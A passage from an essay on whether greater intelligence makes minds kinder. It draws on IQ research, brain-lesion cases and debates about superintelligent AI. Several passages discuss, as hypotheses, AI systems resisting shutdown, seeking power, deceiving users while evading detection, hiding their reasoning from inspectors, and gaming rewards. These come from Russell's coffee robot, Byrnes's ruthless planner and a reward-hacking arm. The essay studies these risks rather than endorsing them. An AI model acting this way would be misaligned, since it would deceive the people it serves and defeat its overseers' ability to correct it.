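Genetic differences account for about half of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Many genetic variants contribute, each with a tiny effect. One study they review linked 187 regions of DNA to intelligence, and *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* has since found 3,842 locations linked to cognitive abilities. In three large studies that Deary and colleagues review, scores that added up the known variants predicted only 4 to 7% of the variation in intelligence.

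Intelligence also depends on circumstances. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found separate effects of schooling, family circumstances and genes in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Some apparent effects of genes may come from the home, because parents provide both. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, a Norwegian study, linked 26 genetic variants to children's school achievement, but only one link remained significant after adjustment for the parents' genes. The adjusted analysis was also less able to detect small effects, so some of the other 25 links may still reflect the children's own genes.

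Severe intellectual disability often comes from a rare new mutation, so the siblings of people who have it average an IQ near 100, while the siblings of people with mild disability average about 85. In *Thinking positively*, Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015) looked for a similar break among very intelligent people, using the test scores of 3 million Swedish conscripts, and found none. The brothers of men in the top 5% scored about 0.8 SDs above average, and twin comparisons suggested that the same genes and circumstances influenced their scores as everyone else's.

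The top 5% begins at an IQ of only about 125, and Shakeshaft and colleagues warn that a higher cut-off might give a different result. But *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* studied 1,409 people with IQs above 170 and found no single protein-altering variant reliably linked to their intelligence.

Clever and dull people mostly have the same kind of brain, with many small differences in how well it works. Nearly all of them can also feel pity and shame, and want other people to like them. The correlation of about zero between intelligence and compassion suggests that whatever makes one human brain quicker than another has little effect on those feelings. We can't infer from it how an intelligent mind would behave without them, because hardly anyone in the samples lacked them. It is therefore a poor basis for predicting that a superintelligence would be indifferent,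 and the correlation of 0.26 is an equally poor basis for predicting that it would be kind.

### Patterns within and between kinds of mind

A relation can even reverse when we move from one kind of mind to another. The scores in this table are invented.

| Mind | Ability | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A, least able | 10 | 50 |
| Kind A, middle | 20 | 55 |
| Kind A, most able | 30 | 60 |
| Kind B, least able | 70 | 10 |
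| Kind B, middle | 80 | 15 |
| Kind B, most able | 90 | 20 |

Within each kind, a mind with 10 more points of ability has 5 more points of kindness. But every mind of kind B has more ability and less kindness than every mind of kind A, and across all six minds the correlation between ability and kindness is -0.89. A psychologist who had met only kind A would predict a kindness of 85 for a mind with an ability of 80, but its actual kindness is 15.

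Brain size is a similar case. Deary and colleagues report that people with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. The correlation is about 0.28 in a British sample of 18,426, and it is much the same in each sex. But this pattern doesn't extend to the comparison between the sexes. The average difference in intelligence between men and women is very small or zero, even though men have considerably larger brains on average. Deary and colleagues think that other features of the brain probably compensate for size.

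Comparisons between species also don't show kindness rising steadily with intelligence. Marmosets are small monkeys that raise their young in cooperative groups. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, they often offer food to the young unprompted, and in tests on captive groups they may share up to 80% of what they get. Chimpanzees are much cleverer, but *Better Together* reports that they seem to cooperate only when it helps them reach their own goals, and that most great apes rarely share food even with relatives. Humans are cleverer still and cooperate more than any other species.

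How a species raises its young may explain its cooperation better than its intelligence does. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* proposes that shared childcare helped start the evolution of both human cooperation and large human brains. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* disputes the claim about brains, pointing out that marmosets and their close relatives also share childcare but have small brains for their size. Neither view gives a reason to expect a mind to be generous just because it is intelligent.

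### The rocket argument

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that people worried about AI had not engaged with research linking higher IQ to less crime and violence. Another replied that larger rockets are safer too, but that nobody would conclude that a hastily built rocket a hundred times larger than the Saturn V must be safe. The commenter's example was that the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, was less likely to blow up than the small rockets of new companies.

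The first commenter answered that we know why larger rockets are safer: an explosion costs more, so their builders spend more on testing. But nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than dull ones. The commenter argued that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in AI, someone should explain why they appear to be related in humans.

The rocket example does show that a real pattern can be useless outside the conditions that produced it. The Soviet Union's N1 was nearly as tall as the Saturn V, but its builders never test-fired the complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed despite the rocket's size.

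The reply is right that the analogy leaves the human pattern unexplained. If clever people behaved better because of something any intelligent mind must have, the pattern would be important evidence about AI, so it was a mistake to dismiss the research. But there is less to explain than the reply implies. Clever people are more law-abiding but not noticeably kinder, and they have ordinary reasons to obey the law.

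The reply also misplaces the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to extend the pattern to AI has to name a cause and show that the AI has it too, but we can decline to extend it without offering a rival explanation. If nobody knew why clever people were law-abiding, we would have to mark every variable in Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram as possibly different in AI, and we couldn't transfer any finding from people to AI.

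*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* fairly objects to demanding certainty. People rely on many patterns without being certain of them, including sunrises and economic trends, so a link between intelligence and goodness could be useful evidence without being a guarantee. But the link may not hold for a superintelligence, because it would be a new kind of mind in a new position of power, whereas tomorrow's sunrise will happen under the same conditions as today's.

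### What would make the extension stronger

Better evidence would come from raising people's ability without teaching them how to behave. School is a poor test because it does both. Iodised salt would be better, since it can raise children's test scores in places where the food lacks iodine. If children given the salt grew up kinder than similar children who went without, including when nobody could reward or punish them, intelligence itself would be a much more likely cause of their kindness.

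Researchers would then need to find the same link between intelligence and generosity in minds built differently from ours. Octopuses, for example, are clever, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. If the cleverer species in many such separate lineages were usually the more generous ones, the pattern would seem less likely to be specific to human brains. Chimpanzees and marmosets don't fit the pattern, since chimpanzees are cleverer but appear to be less generous.

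AI systems could provide a more direct test, as long as developers had not trained them to behave well and the systems had not learned to imitate decent people from their training data. Researchers could measure how conduct varies with ability in weaker systems, use the trend to predict how a stronger system will behave, and then check the prediction. If such predictions held through several changes of design, researchers could place some trust in a prediction about the next step of similar size, but much less in one about a leap to superintelligence.

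## Where do human motives come from, and would an AI acquire them?

Nearly everyone in the studies of intelligence and kindness had a healthy brain, with the usual capacity for pity and shame. A few people lack part of that capacity but score normally on intelligence tests. Their lives give some idea of how much human decency depends on intellect.

### When intellect and concern come apart

The best-known case is a man known to researchers as EVR, who kept the accounts of a home-building firm. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and just above the eyes.

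According to *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), EVR then became so unreliable and disorganised that he lost his job. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt, his long marriage ended, and he eventually moved in with his parents. Yet he did as well as healthy people, or better, on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* adds that his intellect and memory were above average, but that choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

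Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described the case in 1985, called the condition "acquired sociopathy". It differs from psychopathy that begins in childhood. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* explains that EVR had learned how to treat people and had treated them that way for most of his life, but after the operation he no longer acted on what he knew.

He was not a ruthless genius, though, and he harmed himself more than anyone else. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with similar damage lose empathy, have trouble imagining the future, and give up larger rewards for sooner ones more readily than other people do. In one test, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually move towards the good decks, and they start to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad one. The patients keep drawing from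 the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand.

Damage in infancy can have worse effects. In 1999, a team at the University of Iowa described two adults with damage in the front of the brain. One was a woman of 20 who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months old, and the other was a man of 23 who had surgery to remove a brain tumour at three months old. Both had grown up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their brothers and sisters were well adjusted. The table gives some of their test results as percentiles, so a score of 75 means doing better than 75% of people.

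| Test | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 86 | 63 |
| Mental arithmetic | 37 | 63 |
| Verbal reasoning | 37 | 25 |
| Copying patterns with blocks | 75 | 75 |
| Planning puzzle, fifth attempt | 1 | 1 |

Their scores were ordinary except on the planning puzzle, but both treated other people badly. The woman stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man threatened people, sometimes assaulted them, and did nothing for a child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt. Given moral dilemmas, both reasoned like children of about ten, mostly about how to avoid punishment. Patients whose damage came in adulthood could usually still explain the rules, and they seldom stole or attacked anyone.

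Such cases show that normal scores on most intelligence tests, even with a good upbringing, are not enough to make a person care about others. They don't show what a brilliant planner without concern for others would do, because both patients planned badly. Their offences were impulsive, and their attempts to hide them were almost childlike. Human brains use feelings to weigh future outcomes, but there are other ways to do it. A chess program, for example, looks many moves ahead without feeling anything. The patients' bad planning therefore doesn't show that a mind without human feelings would be too incompetent to be dangerous.

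People with Williams syndrome show nearly the opposite pattern. The syndrome is caused by the loss of a stretch of chromosome 7 containing 25 to 27 genes, according to *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*. Estimates of its frequency range from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 20,000 births. *Sensory Processing in Williams Syndrome* gives an average IQ of 55, with much variation, and describes an intense drive to form bonds and little fear of strangers. But *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* reports that people with the syndrome often judge social situations poorly and find it hard to form friendships. A recent review, *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, also warns against mistaking sociability for social understanding.

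Williams syndrome is better evidence about friendliness than about kindness, because people can want company without wanting others to do well. But it does show that a strong attraction to other people doesn't require much general intelligence, and that losing a few dozen genes can strengthen that attraction. Two of those genes are also linked to sociability in the general population. Human social motives therefore depend partly on mechanisms that intelligence tests don't measure. An engineer who reproduced only the abilities those tests measure would have no reason to expect concern for others to come with them.

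### Is the wish to dominate inherited too?

If concern for others requires a specific mechanism, the wish to rule them may require one too. LeCun and Zador made this case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Their definition of intelligence also doesn't specify a goal. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and cleverness helped them gain rank, which helped them have more offspring. We are therefore used to seeing intelligence and the drive to dominate together. AI never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador expect it to have no survival instinct and no urge to take over.

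LeCun and Zador's evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

The elephants are good evidence for this because the comparison is within one species. Males and females have similar brains, so a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain why only the males fight for rank. The females are also evidence against the view that a clever mind must enjoy power.

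But an agent can seek power without enjoying it, because control is a useful step towards almost any goal, as Hinton argued with his example of a trip to the airport. People have no instinct to poison ants, and few enjoy it, but they are very good at it and do it when ants get into the kitchen.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this objection to LeCun in an online debate after the article. He argued that a robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without safeguards. He has since compared future AI to a brilliant member of staff who doesn't want to be the boss.

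LeCun and Zador began by arguing that AI wouldn't seek power unless someone built the drive in, but LeCun's reply to Russell makes a different claim, that engineers will build something in to prevent it. Elephants are no evidence that engineers can do this. The Scientific American article mentions Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, but Asimov based many of his plots on ways his laws could go wrong.

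### What evolution got

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a different lesson from our ancestry. Natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, yet few people have copying their genes as a final goal. We like sweet food, sex, friendship and music. These likings helped our ancestors reproduce, but once people had the technology, they invented contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. By analogy, an AI trained to please its users might end up wanting something that merely went along with pleasing users during training. The difference would show only when the AI had new options, as ours did when we had new technology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes how much danger follows from this.

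The human case proves that a selection process can produce a mind that wants something other than what the process selected for. It is much less clear how often this will happen in AI. Evolution could change only genes, and a person's desires then developed over a lifetime with nobody checking the result. Developers adjust the trained network itself, and can test and retrain it. But developers also choose among networks largely by how they behave, and a network that wanted the wrong thing could behave well until its situation changed.

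The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that the comparison with evolution focuses on the wrong process, and they looked instead at how motives develop within one lifetime. A newborn has some crude inborn rewards, such as pleasure at something sweet. No gene specifies the family dog, but twenty years later the same person may care deeply about that dog, and would refuse a drug that made them happy if taking it meant the dog would die. Some process in the brain reliably turns crude rewards into this kind of care. People are the only general intelligences we know of that care about others, so Turner and Pope think researchers should study how they come to care before designing methods for AI from scratch.

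Turner imagines an alien who says its species solved the problem of giving a machine good values but has forgotten how. The alien leaves behind a few billion working machines made of protein. Researchers would urgently take them apart to learn how they work. We are in roughly that position with people, who can have good values even though we don't fully understand how they acquire them.

One objection is that people aren't good enough to copy, since most of us care little about creatures much weaker than we are. Pope finds it hopeful that people vary in how much they care. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes only about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes such a noticeable difference, deliberately strengthening whatever causes it might go much further. He also points out that although no bird can lift a ton, cargo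 planes fly on the same principles as birds.

The bird comparison helps only once someone has found the principles. Turner wanted to explain which inborn rewards and childhood experiences make people kind, and he admitted that he could do so only in part. Critics also doubted that the process would be stable in a machine. People already alter their own feelings, for example by taking MDMA to feel more affection, and an AI able to edit its own code could change itself far more thoroughly. Turner and Pope make a strong case for studying human motives, but they give little reason to expect that an AI will acquire those motives if nobody studies them.

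### Would a little kindness be enough?

In his 2022 post "Niceness is unnatural", Soares traces human kindness to accidents of our ancestry. Our ancestors lived in small groups, often among relatives, and dealt with the same people for years. They had similar brains, so they could predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. They also weren't clever enough to work out every time whether cooperating would benefit them, and feelings such as affection and guilt made them cooperate anyway. A mind that could do the calculation would get the benefits of cooperation without the feelings.

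Kindness may be less of an accident than this suggests, since marmosets also raise their young together and share food with them, though their brains are very different from ours. But training an AI doesn't involve raising children in a small band, so developers would have to create the conditions for kindness deliberately or find another way to produce it.

Paul Christiano, who once led work on making language models safe at OpenAI, replied to Soares that our survival might not take much kindness. A very powerful AI could have so many resources that sparing humanity would use almost none of them. For example, the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose practically nothing by leaving us our share. An AI willing to devote even a billionth of its resources to what existing people want could therefore spare us, and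 a mind shaped partly by human data might well care that much.

This is a serious objection to the claim that an AI with alien goals would certainly kill everyone, but it assumes that the AI would give up little by sparing us. Losing some sunlight may matter little to a machine that already controls the solar system, but humans could be a real obstacle to a machine still trying to gain that control, since they might switch it off or build a rival. A mild preference for sparing humans might not be enough to protect them then, just as most people would rather not hurt hedgehogs but still build roads.

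Soares also doubts that an AI with a trace of concern for humans would care about the right thing. People are fond of pugs, yet they have bred them to have faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. An AI could similarly be fond of humans without caring much about what humans want for themselves. Christiano's argument also covers only survival. An AI could spare people and still leave them no say over their future.

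### Why planning might be ruthless by default

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute in California, tries to explain which kinds of AI would lack human kindness and why. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, he predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone first invents a way to prevent this. He writes the piece as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who objects that this is a very strange prediction when hardly any human or language model is like that.

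Byrnes argues that if an AI builds up a company over several years or founds a new science, some process must be finding the right actions for it, because random actions would never achieve these things. He knows of only two processes that work well enough.

The first is consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions by searching for those that would bring about a wanted future. He groups it with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. The other is imitative learning, in which developers train a system to predict and reproduce what humans say or do. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way, from their initial training on human writing.

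Planning is ruthless by default because a search considers every plan it can find and ranks them only by how well they achieve the goal. Suppose a planner scores plans by the chance that its user ends up happy. Helping with the user's work scores 90%, and secretly drugging the user scores 99%. The planner will choose the drug because nothing in the score counts against it. The programmers can add a penalty for drugging people, but the search may then find another plan that they didn't think to penalise.

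Penalties for lying have a similar weakness, because training can only punish the lies that someone catches. If an honest answer earns 5 points and a lie earns 8, minus 100 if it is caught, lying scores higher on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 3%. A planner learns from this to avoid getting caught, and a cleverer planner will find more opportunities to lie undetected.

Byrnes appeals to the experience of people who built such systems before language models became dominant, and cites a 2020 DeepMind article. In one example from the article, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to flip the red block upside down. Examples like this are strong evidence that reinforcement learning exploits mistakes in the reward. They are weaker evidence about how a system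 that understood people would treat them, because the robot arm couldn't understand what the researchers meant. But understanding what someone meant doesn't by itself give a planner a reason to do it.

Humans plan too, yet they aren't all ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social drives, inborn sources of motivation that concern other people, such as compassion and the wish for approval. Evolution gave us these drives, but no one yet knows how to program them. The cases of EVR and the two young adults in Iowa fit this explanation reasonably well, though their planning was impaired along with their concern for others.

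Imitators are safer, on this view, because the people they copy mostly aren't ruthless. But Byrnes denies that imitation can lead to superintelligence. He asks us to picture millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern industry in that time without outside instruction. To do the same, the models would have to keep adding their own discoveries to what they had learned, and have some way to tell good ideas from bad ones. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate. They could instead keep what worked, but then they would be learning from consequences, and after enough centuries this would outweigh whatever they had learned from human writing.

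So he expects AI development to end with a ruthless planner in one of two ways. Either language models remain imitators and someone reaches superintelligence with a different kind of AI, which he thinks is more likely, or someone changes language models until they rely mostly on planning.

### Where the argument could fail

Since February, Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis has made it harder to believe that systems built on language models will stay close to what people have already worked out. This doesn't clearly refute Byrnes. Mathematics is especially suitable for reinforcement learning, the method that worries him, because a computer can check a proof and so supply a reward without human judgement. A single theorem is also much less than a series of new sciences, each built on the last. But if language models keep making discoveries and stay decent, his forecast will look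 worse.

When a reader asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three results, in decreasing order of how much they would trouble him:

- A company trains a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text at all, and the model isn't ruthless. He would definitely feel confused.
- A model goes through so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning is no longer in any recognisable language, and it still isn't ruthless. He would probably feel confused.
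- Reinforcement learning produces answers that the original imitator would practically never have given, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. He would perhaps feel confused.

He adds that feeling confused isn't yet changing his mind. Still, the list makes clear that good behaviour in a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning doesn't count against his claim as long as the model's abilities still come mainly from human text.

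Other readers questioned whether planning and imitation are the only routes. One suggested starting from a model with a decent character, letting it think for a long time and training it on the best of what it wrote. Byrnes expects the errors to compound. Another idea was to let models keep notes, so that new knowledge never had to enter the network. Byrnes doubts that notes could replace slow learning. If people who had never seen linear algebra each got one hour to continue the previous person's work, he argues, none of them could master the ideas in time to add anything. His main reason for believing in only two routes is a weak one, that he would have heard of a third.

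The most important objection is that an AI's goals might survive its change from imitator to planner. A model that starts by imitating people might pick up something like their social drives, then become a better planner to serve those drives, as people do when they learn to run a hospital. One reader thought it more than 50% likely that training in good character throughout a model's development would simply produce nice AIs. An AI that judged new lessons by its existing values could even strengthen those values, as people often do.

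Byrnes replies that unlimited learning needs some fixed test of success, and that maximising this test will eventually weaken the model's niceness. That is plausible if the test measures only results, such as profit. It's less convincing if developers reward good character at every stage, because training would then keep reinforcing it. Who is right depends on whether anyone can measure good character well enough to reward it rather than the appearance of it.

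Another reader argued that selection could produce real decency. People who exploit their friends whenever they think they can get away with it tend to be found out, because others are good at reading them and keeping up a false story is hard. Our ancestors chose honest allies, so most people became fairly honest. Developers can watch an AI far more closely than our ancestors could watch each other, and may even be able to inspect its thoughts.

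Byrnes answers that lying tires most people more emotionally than mentally, because they aren't sociopaths. A ruthless AI could work out what an honest one would do and do it for as long as anyone might be watching. Inspecting its thoughts would help reveal the problem, but training it until the inspectors saw nothing wrong might only teach it to hide its thoughts. The human evidence partly supports the reader, since evolution produced people who care and not just people who pretend to. Byrnes suspects this happened because our ancestors weren't clever enough to succeed as full-time schemers, whereas a superintelligence would be.

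Some readers instead doubted his starting point, citing conquest and factory farming as signs that humans are already ruthless. He distinguishes cruelty to enemies from indifference to everyone. To show that people have real concern for others, he describes a retired nurse alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what she does. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter. That is surely right, but one reader replied that a parent's love for a child is about the strongest case he could have picked.

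Byrnes makes a good case that skill at planning doesn't make an agent kind and that simple rewards often go wrong. But his claim that every superintelligence will be ruthless also depends on his arguments about imitation and dilution, which he supports mostly with thought experiments.

### Could programmers copy human social drives?

Byrnes thinks the problem could be solved. In a second piece from 2026, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he asks what would happen if programmers wrote something like our social drives into the reward of an AI that learns as a brain does. He concentrates on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone you like or admire thinks well of you. He would leave out spite and the urge to pick fights,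 which he regards as the same two mechanisms turned against enemies.

A powerful planner motivated only by sympathy would be dangerous, because it might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin to make them feel good. In humans, Approval Reward counters this danger. A child who enjoys her parents' approval gradually becomes proud of being, say, someone who keeps promises and doesn't force things on others. She may then keep a promise even when nobody is there to approve.

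Byrnes worries that this could go wrong in three ways. First, the AI might care about the wrong things. Human sympathy responds to faces, voices and ways of moving, and we can feel it for a teddy bear but lose it for people we regard as enemies. An AI might treat people as we treat bacteria, or devote a lot of resources to the welfare of toys.

He also fears that decency might depend on a small chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he writes, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be so sure of getting away with a lie that it would never imagine this. The repeated game has the same weakness when the other side can no longer retaliate. But he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and he is happy to annoy people when he's confident that he is right, so pride in being honest seems to motivate him more than fear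 of disapproval does. He concludes that motives of this kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

Byrnes still worries that the desire for a certain future might slowly override the desire to act well. An AI that wanted blissful humans and also wanted to respect their customs could gradually change those customs until people asked for heroin. He thinks a far-sighted AI with real pride in its conduct could notice what it was doing and stop. That requires sympathy strong enough to matter but too weak to override everything else, and nobody knows how strong that is.

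People can take pride in almost anything, so Byrnes also asks how an AI might come to take pride in honesty. In his example, a man might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loved wine first and then came to admire others who did. If an AI learned honesty only to win a particular person's approval, Byrnes expects it would learn to seem honest, because seeming honest earns the approval. He prefers to start with an AI that dislikes being confused and delights in understanding, and hopes it would then come to take pride in telling the truth.

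Byrnes imagines an AI that is something like a blunt, truth-loving nerd. It would work out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI and tell them, even if they didn't want to hear it. He admits that this description resembles him. He calls this his favourite plan, but also says that he hates it and expects it to fail.

Even a perfect copy of the human drives might not make an AI kind. In people, those drives have always operated in a human body, through a childhood among other people, and at human speed. Byrnes allows that a person may need all of these to become kind, and no AI company could easily provide them. The woman in Iowa had such a childhood but lacked some of the equipment, and she did not become kind. An AI with the equipment but no childhood would be the reverse case, and there has never been one to study.

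## Does knowing more make a mind want better things?

A mind without human social drives might still develop decent goals if it learned enough about the world to see which goals were worth having. Scott Aaronson makes roughly this case in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a 2023 blog post he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI.

Aaronson believes that education has made people better at getting what they want and has also improved what they want by widening their sympathies. He gives it part of the credit for ending slavery and emancipating women. He argues that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice should want to educate people who already share their values and keep everyone else ignorant. Aaronson rejects the claim that the two are unrelated in practice because he thinks education makes people better.

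Aaronson accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He doesn't name an angle, but 80 degrees between intelligence and good goals, for example, would correspond to a correlation of 0.17. He evidently expects better goals to accompany greater intelligence more often than by chance.

Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as someone with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy may care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals. A paperclip-making AI would have to know more moral philosophy than any human, so it could deceive us better, and never use that knowledge to question its own goal, which he calls possible but not trivial.

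Even if education improves most people, it doesn't follow that it would improve a machine, because its effect may depend on motives people already have. One critic gives the example of a child who steals without realising that it hurts the victim. She may stop once she finds out, but only if she already minds hurting people. A psychopath could learn the same fact and carry on stealing.

Even the great moral reforms may owe more to better information than to better final goals. In the late 1780s, British campaigners against the slave trade printed a diagram of the ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly its crew packed captives below deck. The diagram shocked people who already hated suffering whenever they saw it. Some of them may also have begun to care about strangers for the first time, as Aaronson would say, but it's hard to tell from the historical record whether their goals changed or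 they only learned new facts.

The heroin example has a similar weakness. The drug has to override affections the addict already had, whereas a programmer who rewards a system for its score in a game has nothing to override. The system can become skilled without ever having had good sense. Dung points out that such systems often find a way to collect rewards without playing properly, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely.

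### The wartime test

Aaronson's historical evidence is the Second World War, which he calls a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He says the Nazis' professors were mostly mediocre and resented better colleagues, with a few exceptions such as the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan, while the Allies had John von Neumann, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing. In his account, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. Dung rejects Aaronson's conclusion but accepts much of the history. He adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population.

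But many of them had no real choice. In April 1933, the new government passed a law to remove Jews from public posts, including university chairs. Leo Szilard and Lise Meitner, both on Aaronson's list, came from Jewish families and didn't need exceptional minds to see what was wrong with Hitler. According to Famous Trials, a legal history website, Alfred Rosenberg, the Nazi party's chief ideologist, said at Nuremberg that the regime had let 50,000 Jewish intellectuals cross the border. Rosenberg was on trial and trying to look generous, so his figure isn't a reliable count, but the Nazis did drive talent to the other side.

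People who could have prospered under either side are more informative. Max Planck and David Hilbert, whom Aaronson cites, despised the Nazis. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were supporting Hitler by 1924 and campaigned against Einstein's work as "Jewish physics". Aaronson could reply that Lenard and Stark were bitter and past their best. But if backing Hitler makes us quicker to call a scientist second-rate, we will find a link between ability and opposing him whether or not one exists. Aaronson says he would have expected the philosopher Martin Heidegger to become a Nazi even without knowing that he did, but that is easy to believe in hindsight. In a fairer test, experts would rate each person's work without knowing that person's politics.

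The war was also not simply a contest between a moral side and an immoral one, since Stalin's Soviet Union did most of the land fighting against the German army. The codebreakers certainly contributed to Germany's defeat, but the bomb that the exiled physicists helped to build did not, because Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test.

Aaronson's explanation also has cause and effect in the wrong order for a forecast about AI. He says the Allies attracted clever people because they were more moral. A good or a bad physicist may prefer to work where nobody will kill his family, so his choice doesn't tell us whether becoming cleverer would make him, or anyone else, kinder.

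### The defendants at Nuremberg

Before the main trial of leading Nazis, prison staff gave 21 of the defendants an intelligence test. It was a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then one of the most widely used tests, according to The Vintage News (2016). The average score was 128, which is in about the top 3% of the population. The table shows each man's score, as listed by Famous Trials, sorted by the tribunal's verdict.

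| Verdict | Defendants | Average IQ | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 11 | 126 | 106 to 141 |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120 to 138 |
| Acquittal | 3 | 136 | 130 to 143 |

Julius Streicher, who published a viciously anti-Semitic newspaper, had the lowest score. The banker Hjalmar Schacht had the highest. He had helped to finance rearmament but was sent to a concentration camp in 1944 on suspicion of plotting against Hitler. Arthur Seyss-Inquart came second, with 141. He ruled the occupied Netherlands, where he helped to have opponents shot or sent to camps.

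The men the tribunal acquitted did score higher, but there were only three, and a verdict depends on what prosecutors could prove as well as on what a man did. A clever defendant may also be better at keeping his signature off incriminating documents.

The testers were not ideal. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert had little experience in diagnostic testing, according to The Paris Review. *Anatomy of Malice* (Dimsdale, 2013), a lecture on the same prisoners' inkblot tests, adds that Gilbert and the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley were supposed to assess the prisoners, keep up their morale and advise the prosecution, while pursuing their own ambitions. But the intelligence scores would have to be nearly 30 points too high for the prisoners' true average to be ordinary.

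These scores are strong evidence against the idea that high intelligence protects people from taking part in atrocities. Aaronson never said that it did, and his claim concerns people like Hilbert, whose IQ would have been far above 128. The scores don't show that Nazism appealed to clever people, since ministers and admirals probably score well above average in most countries, and nobody gave the test to a matching group of Allied leaders. Jewish Currents reports that Kelley thought the defendants were morally flawed but ordinary men, much like many top executives.

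### Does schooling improve what people want?

Aaronson's claim about education is easier to test than his reading of the war. Comparing educated people with uneducated ones isn't enough, because intelligent people describe themselves as more tolerant than others do and also tend to stay in school longer, so we could credit school with a difference that was there before. A law that raises the school-leaving age allows a better test. Children born just after the cut-off date have to stay another year, while those born just before it may leave, and the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the first group grew up less prejudiced or more generous, the extra schooling would be the likely cause.

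Researchers would also have to measure what people do, because pupils quickly learn which opinions their teachers like. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) wrote that they knew of studies of business and medical ethics courses, but none that had measured real-world moral behaviour.

Even with a good result, we wouldn't know whether the facts or the moral instruction had caused it. Moral instruction can also do harm. Baldur von Schirach, who led the Hitler Youth, said at Nuremberg that he had no reason to be anti-Semitic until he read *The International Jew*, an American book, at 17. This was a convenient excuse, but the Hitler Youth put millions of young people through a programme meant to change what they wanted, and much of it probably worked.

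Teaching values can therefore make people's goals better or worse, depending on the teacher. If modern schools improve people's goals, developers who train AI systems to have good character could take some encouragement from that. But it would not show that a system trained only to do science would become good just by learning more.

### An argument from moral truth

Aaronson adds that he is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI with wisdom among its goals would not kill us for our iron. Philosophers have a more explicit version of this thought:

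1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them.

If all three premises hold, and the motive is strong enough to win out over others, a superintelligence would behave morally.

The first premise is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, torturing someone for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved. Someone can reject moral realism, regarding morality as a product of human minds, and still very much want humanity to survive.

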